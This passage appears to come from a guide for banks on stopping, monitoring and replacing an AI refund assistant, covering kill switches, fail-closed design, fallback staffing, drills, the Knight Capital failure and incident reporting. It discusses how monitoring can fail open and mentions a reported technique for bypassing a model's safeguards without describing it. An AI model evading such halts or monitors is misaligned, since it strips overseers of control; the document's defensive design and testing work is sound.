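An outage at Microsoft on 12 and 13 November 2026 created the same uncertainty on a larger scale. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes how the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payments and applications closed over the weekend even as Microsoft began restoring service. The council checked its services and reopened them one at a time, and they were working again by Monday afternoon. Even once Microsoft could report that its systems were healthy, only the council could establish which of its own transactions had gone through. AI didn't cause the outage, but the article warns that an agent could do serious damage if it blindly retries unfinished work when its connection returns. It might, for example, buy the same thing twice.

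If the £30 turns out not to have been due, the bank posts a reversing entry, a debit of £30 linked to the original credit, so that the account history shows both. The reversal needs its own request number, or a retry could take £30 from the customer twice. The reversal could also push her into an unarranged overdraft if she has spent the money. If a payment has gone to another bank, the first bank can't reverse it in its own books and has to ask the recipient's bank to return it.

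A fault can continue after the stop if messages are still queued. If the account system is running an hour behind, about 119 refunds are waiting, and withdrawing the assistant's login doesn't remove them. The bank needs a way to pause the queue and move its contents to a holding area where staff can check them. It should do the same with messages to customers, and send "your refund is on its way" only after the account system has confirmed the credit. Giving each queued message an expiry time prevents a weekend's worth of instructions from all taking effect on Monday.

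Steptoe advises institutions to consider whether they can identify affected customers and reconstruct erroneous actions. For each refund, that takes a record of:

- the request number and the time of each step;
- the customer's own words and the reply she received;
- the versions of the model, instructions and policy documents in use;
- the tool request and the account system's response;
- the name of anyone who approved the refund.

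The software should write one entry before it sends a request and another when the result comes back. Staff can then find half-finished cases by searching for requests without results. Recording the document version is just as important, because it lets the bank list everyone whose refund depended on the outdated fee rule without staff rereading every case. The bank should store the record where the assistant can't change it.

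### When the monitoring fails

A system fails closed if it halts when its monitoring fails, and fails open if it carries on. The example bank's assistant fails closed if logging stops for five minutes. Suppose logging fails for 20 minutes once a month (an invented figure). The rule would delay about 30 requests each time. If the assistant carried on, it would make about 40 decisions without a record, and at the tolerated error rate, only one in 200 of those would be wrong. On these figures, failing open looks less harmful.

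The figures assume that logging failures and wrong decisions are unrelated, but they are often related. A bad software update can cause both, and an attacker may disable the logs first. The bank would then have no record of what the assistant did when it most needed one, and it wouldn't know how long the problem would last. Failing closed after a short grace period seems right for refunds, because waiting does little harm and the bank risks about ten unrecorded refunds, or £500, in the five minutes. Failing closed would be wrong for blocking lost cards, because that can't wait.

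Some systems fail open by accident. If the feed that counts refunds breaks, the hourly total stays at zero and the £3,000 cap never triggers. Microsoft's content filter screens a model's inputs and outputs, and Microsoft advises developers who use it to check that the filter's result contains no error. An application that skips this check could treat a reply the filter never assessed as having passed.

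A safer design gives the assistant a permission that expires after a few minutes unless the monitoring system renews it. Trains have long had a similar device, a handle or pedal that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. The bank doesn't have to get a stop command through to a failing system, because the assistant can't issue refunds once its permission expires. The drawback is that a network problem can also halt the assistant by blocking renewals, so the bank has to set an expiry time longer than most brief outages.

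### How many staff the fallback needs

The number of full-time staff needed to take over is

staff = requests per week × minutes per request ÷ 60 ÷ working hours per person.

Suppose staff take 6 minutes to decide a refund from scratch and 1.5 minutes to approve one that the assistant has prepared, and a full-time employee has 28 hours a week for cases after holidays, sickness, breaks and training. These figures are invented. A bank should time its own staff, because the number of employees it needs is proportional to the handling time.

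| Fallback | Requests for staff per week | Minutes each | Hours per week | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approve what the assistant prepares | 20,000 | 1.5 | 500 | 18 |
| Staff decide everything | 20,000 | 6 | 2,000 | 72 |
| Fixed rules settle 60%, staff decide the rest | 8,000 | 9 | 1,200 | 43 |

The example bank has about 18 approvers today. If the whole assistant stopped, they could decide about 5,000 requests a week, a quarter of those the bank receives. A three-day halt would leave a backlog of about 6,400 requests, which the approvers would need about nine days to clear after the assistant returned.

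Seventy-two people are enough only if customers can wait for a reply. For a live service, the bank can estimate waiting times with A. K. Erlang's queueing formula, developed for telephone exchanges. At 119 requests an hour, arriving at random and taking 6 minutes each on average, about 12 people are busy at any moment. With exactly 12 on duty, the average wait would settle at about an hour. With 13 it would be under 4 minutes, and with 15 about 35 seconds. Keeping 15 people on duty around the clock takes 90 full-time staff. It would be cheaper to promise a reply within two days and keep a live line for customers who urgently need the money.

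Card disputes would add only a tenth to the number of requests, but if staff need 30 minutes for each dispute (also an invented figure), the fallback would need another 36 people. So a bank that plans its fallback by counting requests will have too few staff for the disputes.

Staff also need practice, current logins and authority to make refunds. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends written emergency procedures, trained operators and up-to-date contact details, so that an agent's failure causes a brief manual period rather than a prolonged outage. Drills help, but regular work is better practice. If each of the 72 people decided refunds for two hours a week, they would handle 1,440 cases, about 7% of the total. The bank would save less from automation, but its fallback staff would know the current fee rules and find out quickly if their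 logins had stopped working.

### Fixed rules and earlier models

A fixed-rule process can settle the simple cases. For example, it might refund any fee of up to £50 if the customer has had no other refund in the past year and the bank's records confirm the charge. Staff would then decide the harder cases, which is why the table allows 9 minutes for each.

The rules can't account for a customer's explanation, so the process should grant refunds but not refuse them. A customer who doesn't qualify may have been in hospital when the fee arose, so a person should review her case. The bank will pay some refunds it doesn't owe, but it can estimate the cost beforehand by running the rules on past requests. The process also needs its own hourly cap, since customers may learn the rules and apply for everything that qualifies.

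An earlier model is quicker to bring in than 43 people, but it may have the same fault if both versions use the same fee document or supplier. It is therefore a good fallback when a change caused the fault, but a poor one when the bank doesn't know the cause. If the bank has changed its tools or fee rules since it last used the earlier version, it has to update and retest that version before relying on it.

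### What the customer sees

A customer who is halfway through a conversation needs to know whether her request still exists and whether the bank has sent any money. The bank might write:

> Our assistant is unavailable. We have saved your request, and your reference is 4471. We have not sent any money yet. A member of staff will reply by 6 pm tomorrow. If you need the money sooner, please call us.

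The fallback message should include a statement about the customer's money only if the account system confirms it. If the stop interrupts a refund, the message should read "we are checking whether your refund has gone through". The phone number in the message has to reach a person, because a customer sent back to the halted assistant gets no help.

Staff should receive the whole conversation so that the customer doesn't have to explain everything again. They shouldn't rely on the assistant's summary, because the assistant may be faulty, and if it used an old rule, its summary will probably sound as confident as usual. If the customer has already received an answer that may be wrong, staff should say so when they reply, because the customer may be about to act on it.

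### What to ask of suppliers

When a supplier runs the assistant, a contractual right to suspend it is worth much less if the bank has to phone the supplier outside working hours to use it. The bank's own account system can refuse the supplier's login, and the bank should keep that power whatever the contract says. The contract should cover what the bank can't do alone by requiring the supplier to stop its side within a stated time, preserve the records and charge no penalty for a suspension that turns out to be unnecessary.

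Mayer Brown recommends that the contract state what a supplier's agent may and may not do. A customer service agent might be allowed to answer account questions and book appointments but not to waive fees or issue refunds. The firm also suggests that the supplier report every action outside those limits, even if the contract gives the bank a remedy only for material ones. The example bank would need those reports to apply its stop criterion for unauthorized actions.

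The bank also needs notice before the supplier changes the model. National Law Review notes that a vendor may add AI functions to an existing product without the bank understanding the change in risk. Thirty days' notice would give the example bank time to rerun its tests, but only if it can keep using the old version until it finishes, so the contract should cover both. Suppliers will reasonably want an exception for urgent security fixes. For those, the bank can ask for notice at the time of the change and restore staff approval until it has tested the new version.

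Several of a bank's products can depend on the same model without the bank having planned it. Suppose the refund assistant, the complaint-sorting tool and the AI judge that reviews finished cases come from separate vendors but all use the same model. If that model fails, the bank loses the assistant and two of its ways of finding errors. The fallback plans may also count the same people twice. If refunds need 72 staff and complaints need 30, a pool of 80 can cover either failure but not both. The bank can find these overlaps by recording each product's underlying model in its inventory and adding up the fallback staff needed if each model fails.

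In the US, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors and New York's financial regulator each issued guidance in September 2026 that covers vendor risks, including concentration, according to National Law Review's *State Regulators Sharpen Focus on AI Risk Management and Supervision*.

### When the supplier stops the model

The US government's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone, also shows that a supplier may have to stop a model that its customers want to keep using. Anthropic had released one of the two, Claude Fable 5, three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June (10:21 pm in London). The company's other models stayed available. The government was concerned about a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.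 Customers would not have predicted the stop from their own monitoring, and a notice clause could not have delayed it because the order took effect immediately.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, confirmed the return on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives that date only for the company's own services, with access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow as quickly as possible. If the example bank had depended on Fable 5, it would have received about 54,000 refund requests in those 19 days, and its 18 approvers could have decided fewer than 14,000 of them. Few banks are likely to have used a three-day-old model to serve customers, so the episode is better evidence that such a stop can happen than of how much harm it would do.

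A second model from Anthropic would have been enough in June, because the order covered only two models. A model from another company protects against more kinds of failure, but it costs more because the bank has to adapt its instructions and test the whole workflow again. The bank has to do this before the stop, or it must either keep customers waiting while it tests or give them an untested assistant. A bank that already has 72 trained people may reasonably decide not to pay for a second model, though few banks will keep that many once the assistant is working well.

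Anthropic also added a stricter filter to Fable 5 before it returned. The filter blocks the reported technique but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A refund assistant would rarely trigger a filter aimed at cyberattacks, but a bank that used Fable 5 to write software would now get some of its answers from a different model. The example bank's last stop criterion is any difference from the approved version, so an assistant built on Fable 5 would have stayed off after 1 July until the bank had tested the changed version.

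## Testing the stop

An untested stop can fail for reasons that don't appear in any design document, such as an expired login or a phone number that no one answers. The bank can start with tests on old data, which put no service at risk, and work up to a drill on real requests.

### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the bank runs its stop criteria over stored cases in the order they arrived and records which ones would have triggered a stop and when. Suppose the example bank replays six months of cases and finds that the £3,000 hourly cap would have halted refunds on the first working day of every month, when monthly fees appear and many customers ask about them. The bank could then raise the cap for those days before a false stop inconveniences customers.

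The bank should replay the refunds the assistant proposed rather than the payments made. Every refund so far has needed staff approval, and the bad ones staff rejected never reached the payment records, so a replay of payments would make the assistant look better than it was. The replay should also use only the information staff had at the time, since a complaint that arrived in March couldn't have triggered a halt in February. If the bank changes a limit to suit these six months, it needs to test the new limit on different months.

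A replay shows how often the criteria would have caused a false stop and whether they would have caught the faults the bank already knows about. It can't test for faults that have never happened or show whether anyone can carry out the stop. The only risk to customers is to their privacy, because staff are using old conversations for a new purpose.

### Planting faults in a test copy

Engineers call deliberately causing faults "fault injection". Netflix popularized one version with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. The usual method is to record what normal service looks like, predict what a fault will do to it, cause the fault, and compare the result with the prediction. A bank should start with a copy of the workflow that has invented customers and no access to real accounts.

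| Planted fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Replace the fee rules with last year's | The check of finished cases finds the wrong refunds |
| Switch off the permission check and request an £80 refund | The whole workflow halts after one refund |
| Freeze the hourly refund total at zero | An alarm reports the missing data, and refunds stop |
| Delay the account system's confirmations, then order a halt | Staff find each payment by its request number and pay nobody twice |
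| Block the network path that carries the stop order | The assistant's permission expires, and refunds stop anyway |
| Order a return to the earlier version | The earlier version runs with matching instructions, data and tools |

Returning to an earlier version deserves as much testing as the off switch, because a mistaken repair can add to the damage. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated a dormant program while installing new software and lost $440 million within 45 minutes, according to American Banker. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's staff had tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off the old program on those servers too.

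Planting faults in a test copy shows whether the software responds to the problems somebody thought of. But the copy doesn't have the live system's busy periods, and its logins and queues may differ from the live ones. Customers are at risk only if the copy isn't fully separate from the live system, for example if it can still send real text messages, so the bank should check that it is separate before planting any faults.

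### Talking through a fault

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would decide on a halt talk through an invented fault. The leader might begin: "It's 10:40 on Friday night. Four customers have complained about the same fee since noon, which is one short of the limit. A call handler thinks the assistant is misquoting the fee, and the duty manager isn't answering." The participants explain what they would do next, and the leader adds new facts as they go. They should look up the real phone numbers and open the real control screen so that they find out if, for example, a number is out of date.

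Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a bank needs a rehearsed plan, which should also specify who notifies the regulator and the customer. Discussing the plan takes little effort and can reveal that two managers each expected the other to decide. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) recommends adding AI scenarios to the tabletop exercises and continuity tests that banks already run.

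The exercise should also make people decide how much to stop. In *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, Meghji suggests that bank boards ask what would happen in the first hour after staff discover an AI system behaving abnormally. He doesn't accept "we'd turn it off" as an answer, and wants banks to be able to slow the system, restrict it or restore human approval before stopping it completely. Meghji was chief innovation officer at the US deposit insurer, the FDIC, and now runs a technology company.

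A discussion can't measure how quickly staff would stop the system, because the participants are already present and available. It doesn't test the switch either. It poses no direct risk to customers, but if it goes well, it can leave managers too confident in a switch that nobody has used.

### A drill on live traffic

In a live drill, the bank halts the assistant for a small share of real requests and serves those customers through the fallback. This tests the people, the software and the fallback together under working conditions. Chabria says that a kill switch doesn't count as a control until it has been tested in production. To halt only the drill's requests, the bank needs to route them through a separate lane with its own login.

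Meghji warns that taking an AI system offline without a fallback is itself an operational incident. That is a good reason to start with a small drill during staffed hours. The bank should leave out urgent requests and customers it knows to be vulnerable, and use invented customers to test the specialist help they would need. It should also decide in advance what will end the drill early, since the real customers in it may have to wait longer for their money.

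A small drill can't show how the fallback would handle full traffic, because some resources are shared. The help desk might renew one expired login in ten minutes but need all day for twenty. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, since even a stop that fails one time in four would pass ten drills in a row about 6% of the time.

### What to measure

A drill can measure each part of the time to stop. Time to detect runs from the start of the fault until the software, or a person who can act, recognises that the fault meets a stop criterion. Time to decide runs from then until the order to halt. Time to execute runs from the order to the last action the assistant completes, which may come minutes after the control screen shows "stopped". Testers know exactly when the fault in a drill began, whereas the bank often has to estimate this after a real fault.

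The bank should count the actions completed after the order to stop, using the account system's records, because the assistant's own log may be incomplete. It should also count the cases where it can't tell whether an action took effect. A halt will usually leave a few of these, so the useful figure is how many remain unresolved an hour later.

Waiting time on the fallback is the time from the customer's request to the reply from staff. The average can be misleading because it leaves out people who gave up or never got into the queue, so the bank should also report the longest wait and the number of people it failed to serve.

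### A drill that failed

Suppose the example bank has reached its goal of operating without staff approval and runs a drill on a fifth of its traffic, about 24 requests an hour. All the times and limits in this drill are invented. The testers script a reply that shows one invented customer another invented customer's balance. They switch off the automatic check for those two accounts to find out whether staff will catch the disclosure.

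| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The scripted reply discloses the balance |
| 10:07 | A tester playing the customer phones the bank |
| 10:12 | The call handler recognises that a stop criterion applies |
| 10:21 | The duty manager orders the halt |
| 10:22 | New requests start going to staff |
| 10:24 | The assistant's last refund goes through |
| 10:40 | Staff resolve the only case in an unknown state |
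| 11:22 | 9 customers are waiting |
| 12:22 | 18 customers are waiting, and the queue is full |
| 14:22 | The drill ends, after the queue has rejected 18 more customers |

The bank stopped the assistant 24 minutes after the fault began, and every measurement of the halt itself was within its limit.

| Measurement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 15 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Time to decide | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |
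| Time to execute | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Refunds completed after the order | 3 | 2 |
| Cases in an unknown state after an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Longest wait for staff | 60 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Customers the queue rejected | 0 | 18 |

The drill still failed, because a halt isn't safe without a working fallback. The bank had assigned three people to the fallback and expected them to decide 30 refunds an hour, at 6 minutes each. But one person's login had expired, and the other two hadn't decided refunds from scratch for months. They took 8 minutes each, or 15 refunds an hour between them. Everyone was watching the switch, so nobody noticed that the queue was growing by 9 cases an hour or that, once it reached its limit of 18, the software showed customers an error page.

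If the bank had renewed the login but staff had remained slow, they would have handled 22.5 requests an hour and the queue would have filled in 12 hours. If the two people with working logins had worked at the planned speed, the queue would have filled in 4.5 hours. The bank has to fix both problems or assign more people.

A shorter drill would have missed the failure. After an hour on the fallback, only 9 people were waiting, and the last of them faced a 36-minute wait, well within the limit. But the four-hour drill went on too long for the customers in it. The bank should have ended it at about 12:02, when the wait reached an hour. Because the fault was invented, the bank could have sent new requests back to the assistant and spared the 18 people who got an error page.

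One delay is worth fixing even though the test was passed. The stop criterion for disclosing another customer's data allows any member of staff to halt the assistant, but the call handler spent 9 minutes finding a manager. With practice and a clear assurance that nobody would blame her for a false alarm, she could have stopped the assistant in about 15 minutes instead of 24.

### When to repeat the tests, and who should run them

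A test result applies to the workflow as it was when it was tested. Steptoe reports that, under the OCC's framework too, validating a changing system once may not be enough.

After a change of model, the bank should replay past requests through the new model and plant the faults again, since the new model might try another tool when one is missing. A new permission needs its own planted faults and a check that the stop removes it, because a stop built for refunds could leave the assistant able to settle card disputes. When the bank changes supplier, it should run a drill that includes calling the new supplier's emergency number outside office hours. Staff changes are easier to overlook because the software stays the same. A new duty manager should go through a discussion exercise, and the bank should repeat the fallback drill when trained staff leave or move to other work.

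The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to regularly test their means of detecting anomalies. They must also test the continuity and recovery plans for the systems behind all their functions at least once a year, and again after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions. A function is critical or important if its disruption would materially harm the firm's finances or the continuity of its services. Fee refunds probably wouldn't qualify, but the yearly test would still cover them. DORA doesn't apply to the example bank's British business, but the bank could use it as a template.

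The more detailed EU rules, which Springlex's *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* (2024) reproduces, call for severe but plausible scenarios that challenge the assumptions behind the plan. Where relevant, firms must consider the failure of a supplier or political risks in the supplier's home country. The US order that took two Anthropic models out of service in June would be a realistic scenario. The tests must also verify that critical or important functions can run "for a sufficient period of time" on the fallback and that normal service can resume. Firms must document the results and report any deficiencies to their management body.

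Some firms, chosen by supervisors, also undergo a tougher test at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. This test is meant to find security weaknesses, so it wouldn't replace a drill of the stop. But it shows that EU lawmakers consider live testing worth some risk to the service, provided the firm controls that risk. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) reports that non-binding guidance from BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, places AI systems, particularly language models, within the testing and supplier rules firms already follow.

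DORA requires all but the smallest firms to use independent testers, who can be employees if the firm avoids conflicts of interest. At the example bank, internal audit could choose the fault and the time, keep both from the project team, and judge the results. The usual staff should still carry out the halt, because the bank is also testing their performance. Greenberg Traurig notes that the OCC's framework suggests more frequent or deeper independent challenge for some systems that change quickly or have a lot of autonomy. The results may also be useful in an inspection. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners now ask about kill switches during standard examinations.

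### How ready firms are

Surveys suggest that few firms test their stops, but the best-known figure, the 72% in American Banker's headline about missing kill switches, doesn't measure this. For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer asked, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" The 72% is the sum of the two most common answers, regulatory reporting of AI failures (38%) and kill-switch protocols (34%). The remaining respondents chose customer remediation or preparedness for adversarial attacks.

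The four shares add up to 100%, so each respondent apparently chose one area, and the published results include no option for being well prepared in all of them. The kill switch figure could therefore be too high, because a bank with a tested kill switch might still have chosen it as its weakest area. The figure could also be too low, because a bank with no kill switch and even worse reporting would have counted only under reporting.

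The misreading began in the press release, where Wolters Kluwer (2026) said that 34.35% of respondents had reported that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The survey hadn't asked that. The company's compliance division, which published the report, sells products to banks and benefits if they feel unprepared. That doesn't make the answers false, but it is a reason to check the wording of the question before repeating the headline.

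*The AI Security Gap* (2026) by ISACA, an association of IT audit, security and risk professionals, reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. According to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% didn't know whether a documented process existed, and 56% didn't know how long a halt would take after a security incident. An earlier ISACA release (2026) reports that 32% thought they could halt a system within an hour.

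ISACA's poll is better evidence than the 72% headline because it asked about testing, but it covers all industries, and ISACA sells AI training and credentials. An auditor who doesn't know how long a halt takes may have a colleague who does. The 32% gave estimates, which may not have come from a drill. The example bank could truthfully have given the same answer because it stopped its assistant in 24 minutes, even though it then left 18 customers with an error page.

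## Halting the workflow, repairing harm and restarting

During an incident, staff may have to halt a system before they know what has gone wrong. Knight Capital's failure of 1 August 2012 is the best-documented case of a financial firm that couldn't halt its automation, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published detailed findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

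### How Knight Capital lost control of its orders

Knight was a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split incoming orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other venues. The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a programme for retail orders, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, it moved the code that counted completed shares and determined when Power Peg should stop, and didn't retest Power Peg afterwards.

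Over several days from 27 July, Knight copied the new code onto the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customer's original order was complete.

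Between 8:01 am and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't set these emails up as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

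Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off Power Peg on those too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The SEC put the loss at more than $460 million, while American Banker reported $440 million. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

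Knight's staff could have disconnected the router before they understood the Power Peg fault, because they needed that understanding only to repair it. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The firm already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

### The kill functions that trading rules require

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires US brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls designed to block duplicate orders, orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

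Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of the unexecuted orders it has sent to trading venues. The firm must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader responsible, which lets it cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades. If Knight had cancelled every waiting order at 10 am, it would still have owned billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares.

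The example bank has rough equivalents. Its £3,000 hourly cap blocks refunds in advance, as the US rule requires for orders, and holding the queue stops refunds that the assistant has already requested.

Errors in customer service are harder to detect than Knight's trading errors. Knight's positions were far over a numerical limit, which a simple program could have detected, but an assistant can misquote a rule without causing a sudden change in any total. The harm is also harder to undo. Cancelling an order leaves a customer roughly where she started, whereas a customer who has read a false answer may already have acted on it. An investor can often use another broker during a halt, but only the bank that charged a fee can refund it. A bank therefore spends much longer finding and repaying customers than halting the system.

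### Who may halt and who may overrule

*Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026) argues that a bank must decide before an incident who can take a system offline, what triggers that decision and who explains the failure to the regulator. Duffus and May write that when a committee shares the authority, action tends to stall when speed matters most. Both work for the compliance vendor Wolters Kluwer, but Knight Capital's failure to stop its faulty trading system for 45 minutes in 2012 supports their argument.

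The example bank's procedure might look like this (the times are invented):

| Time since the alarm | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Halt the part named in the stop criterion | Software, the duty manager or any member of staff |
| 5 minutes | Send customers to the fallback; hold queued refunds and messages | Duty manager |
| 15 minutes | Tell staff what has halted and what to say to customers | Duty manager |
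| 30 minutes | Copy the running version; suspend deletion of records | Technical staff |
| 1 hour | Inform the accountable owner and the compliance officer | Duty manager |
| 2 hours | Decide which regulators to inform, and by when | Compliance officer |
| Following days | Find the cause; find and repay the customers | Two separate teams |
| Once the restart conditions are met | Approve the restart | Accountable owner |

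Many people can halt the assistant but only one can approve its return, because a wrong halt is cheap and a wrong restart can be expensive. Suppose an hour's halt costs £200 in overtime and delay (an invented figure), while a fault that pays £50 on every request costs about £6,000 an hour. Keeping the assistant running for another hour makes sense only if

probability of the fault × £6,000 < £200,

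which means a probability below 1 in 30. A call handler who thinks there is a 5% chance of such a fault should therefore halt the assistant without asking anyone. By the same calculation, the bank should keep the assistant off until the chance that the fault remains is below 1 in 30. Anyone who talks to customers can form a 5% suspicion, but it takes tests and records to become 97% sure that a fault has gone.

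On these figures, a milder fault costing £120 an hour wouldn't justify a full halt even if the bank were certain the fault existed, so restoring staff approval is the better response. But the calculation counts only money, so the bank can't use it alone to decide how to respond to a disclosure of customers' data.

Staff also need a way to halt the assistant, such as a button on their screens. Steptoe notes that the OCC's framework highlights whether staff have the "practical ability to intervene".

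Overruling a halt returns the assistant to service, so the bank should treat it as a restart. The bank can keep a faster process for obvious false alarms. If a broken counter caused the halt, for instance, the accountable owner could lift it within the hour once someone from the risk team had confirmed the error. Neither the supplier nor a product manager whose targets depend on the assistant should be able to overrule a halt. Senior executives have to accept this limit too, or in practice one of them will be able to overrule a halt with a phone call.

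### Keeping evidence and telling people

Technical staff should copy the system before anyone repairs it, including the model version, instructions, policy documents, settings and queued messages. If the supplier deletes its logs after 30 days, the bank should ask the supplier on the first day to keep them. A National Law Review article advises banks to plan how they will preserve prompts and activity logs. It adds that an AI incident may require an investigation and repayments to customers even when security monitoring finds no intrusion. A response plan triggered only by a detected intrusion would not start in such cases.

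The bank should also record who raised the alarm, who decided what, and when, including any decision not to halt. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) notes that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether human oversight was effective.

Staff who serve customers need a short notice they can act on immediately, for example, "The assistant has been telling some customers they have 30 days to claim a fee refund, when they actually have 60. Please handle all refund requests yourselves." The bank can publish the correct rule in its app the same day, without waiting for a complete list of misinformed customers.

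One named compliance officer, with a deputy, should inform the supervisor. The people repairing the fault will be too busy to watch the deadlines.

### Reporting deadlines

Different rules can apply to the same incident, and each deadline starts from a different event.

| Rule | What the firm must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | A major incident affecting the firm's technology | First report 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware |
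| GDPR (EU and UK versions) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the firm becomes aware |
| US banking agencies' rule of 2021 | A security or systems incident that materially disrupts the bank, or is likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines that it has occurred |
| FCA notification rules (UK) | Among other things, a matter that could affect the firm's service and seriously harm customers | Immediately |

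The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets DORA's deadlines for reporting major incidents. A bank must send its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of learning of it, so a bank that learns of an incident at 3 pm on Monday and classifies it at 2 pm on Tuesday has one hour left. If classification takes longer than 24 hours, the bank still gets four hours from classification. It must send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, even if nothing has changed, and an update when normal service returns. The final report is due within a month of the latest intermediate report and must cover the root causes and the costs. Some smaller firms can wait until noon on the next working day when a deadline falls on a weekend, but banks can't do this for the first two reports.

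The first report must also state when and how the firm detected the incident and whether it activated a continuity plan. A bank that starts its incident log only after the repair will have to reconstruct these details from memory.

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches may change. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* describes an EU proposal to extend the deadline to 96 hours, require reports only for high-risk breaches and let firms submit GDPR and DORA reports through a single entry point. This was still a proposal in March 2026, according to Alston & Bird, and it is separate from the AI Act amendment that entered into force in July. A bank should plan for 72 hours until a longer deadline applies.

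Showing one customer's balance to another is a personal data breach, but misquoting a refund rule is not. Misinforming a few hundred customers about refunds would probably not be a major incident under DORA either. It may still be sensible for the bank to tell the supervisor, who would otherwise learn of the problem from complaints.

### Three days of wrong answers

Suppose the example bank has dropped staff approval, and on Monday at 9 am its supplier updates the model without changing the version name. The bank's version check finds no difference. The bank gives customers 60 days to claim back a fee, but the updated model sometimes tells them 30. At 9 am on Thursday, the fifth complaint in 24 hours about this statement reaches the duty manager. The time limit applies to every fee, so she halts the whole assistant. (The details of this incident are invented.)

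The assistant handled about 8,570 conversations in those three days, and the bank doesn't yet know what share of them included the false answer. If staff read 400 of the conversations at random and find 8 false answers, the error rate in the sample is 2%, which suggests that about 171 customers were affected. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to 335, so staff shouldn't end the search just because they have found 171.

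Legal 500 reports that under the OCC's framework, a bank may identify every affected customer, assess the harm to each and independently verify that the repair is complete. Finding every affected customer is the hardest of these tasks.

#### Finding the customers

The quickest way to find some of the customers who may have lost money is to search account records for people who used the assistant during the three days, had a fee between 31 and 60 days old and got no refund. Staff can run that search in an hour and start paying the clear cases the same day. But the search misses people who got the right decision but were told the wrong rule and may rely on it next time, so staff have to examine the conversations too.

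The bank should read all 8,570 conversations for this one false answer, and use a text search to decide which to read first. A search for "30 days" would miss "a month" and "four weeks". Suppose a broader search picks out 1,200 conversations, and staff find 160 false answers in them. They then read a random 400 of the remaining 7,370 and find none. By the earlier rule of 3 ÷ n, up to 0.75% of the remainder, or about 55 conversations, could still contain the false answer. That is too many to leave when the expected total is 171. Reading all 8,570 at 1.5 minutes each would take 214 hours, which is about a week's work for eight people at the 28 hours of casework each that the fallback calculation assumed.

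Readers also miss things. If two teams read everything independently, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many customers both teams missed:

estimated total = found by team A × found by team B ÷ found by both.

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose team A finds 150 customers, team B finds 140, and 123 are on both lists. The estimated total is 171. Together the teams have found 167 different customers, so about 4 are still missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same cases, such as answers in another language. The notice in the app may reach some of the customers both teams missed.

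The second reading brings the work to 428 hours. At £20 an hour, that costs about £8,600, which is more than the refunds will cost. The search is still needed because customers who believed the false answer have no reason to complain, and would be missed if the firm paid only those who did.

#### Correcting, compensating and checking

Once staff have the full list, they can sort the customers by what the false answer did to them.

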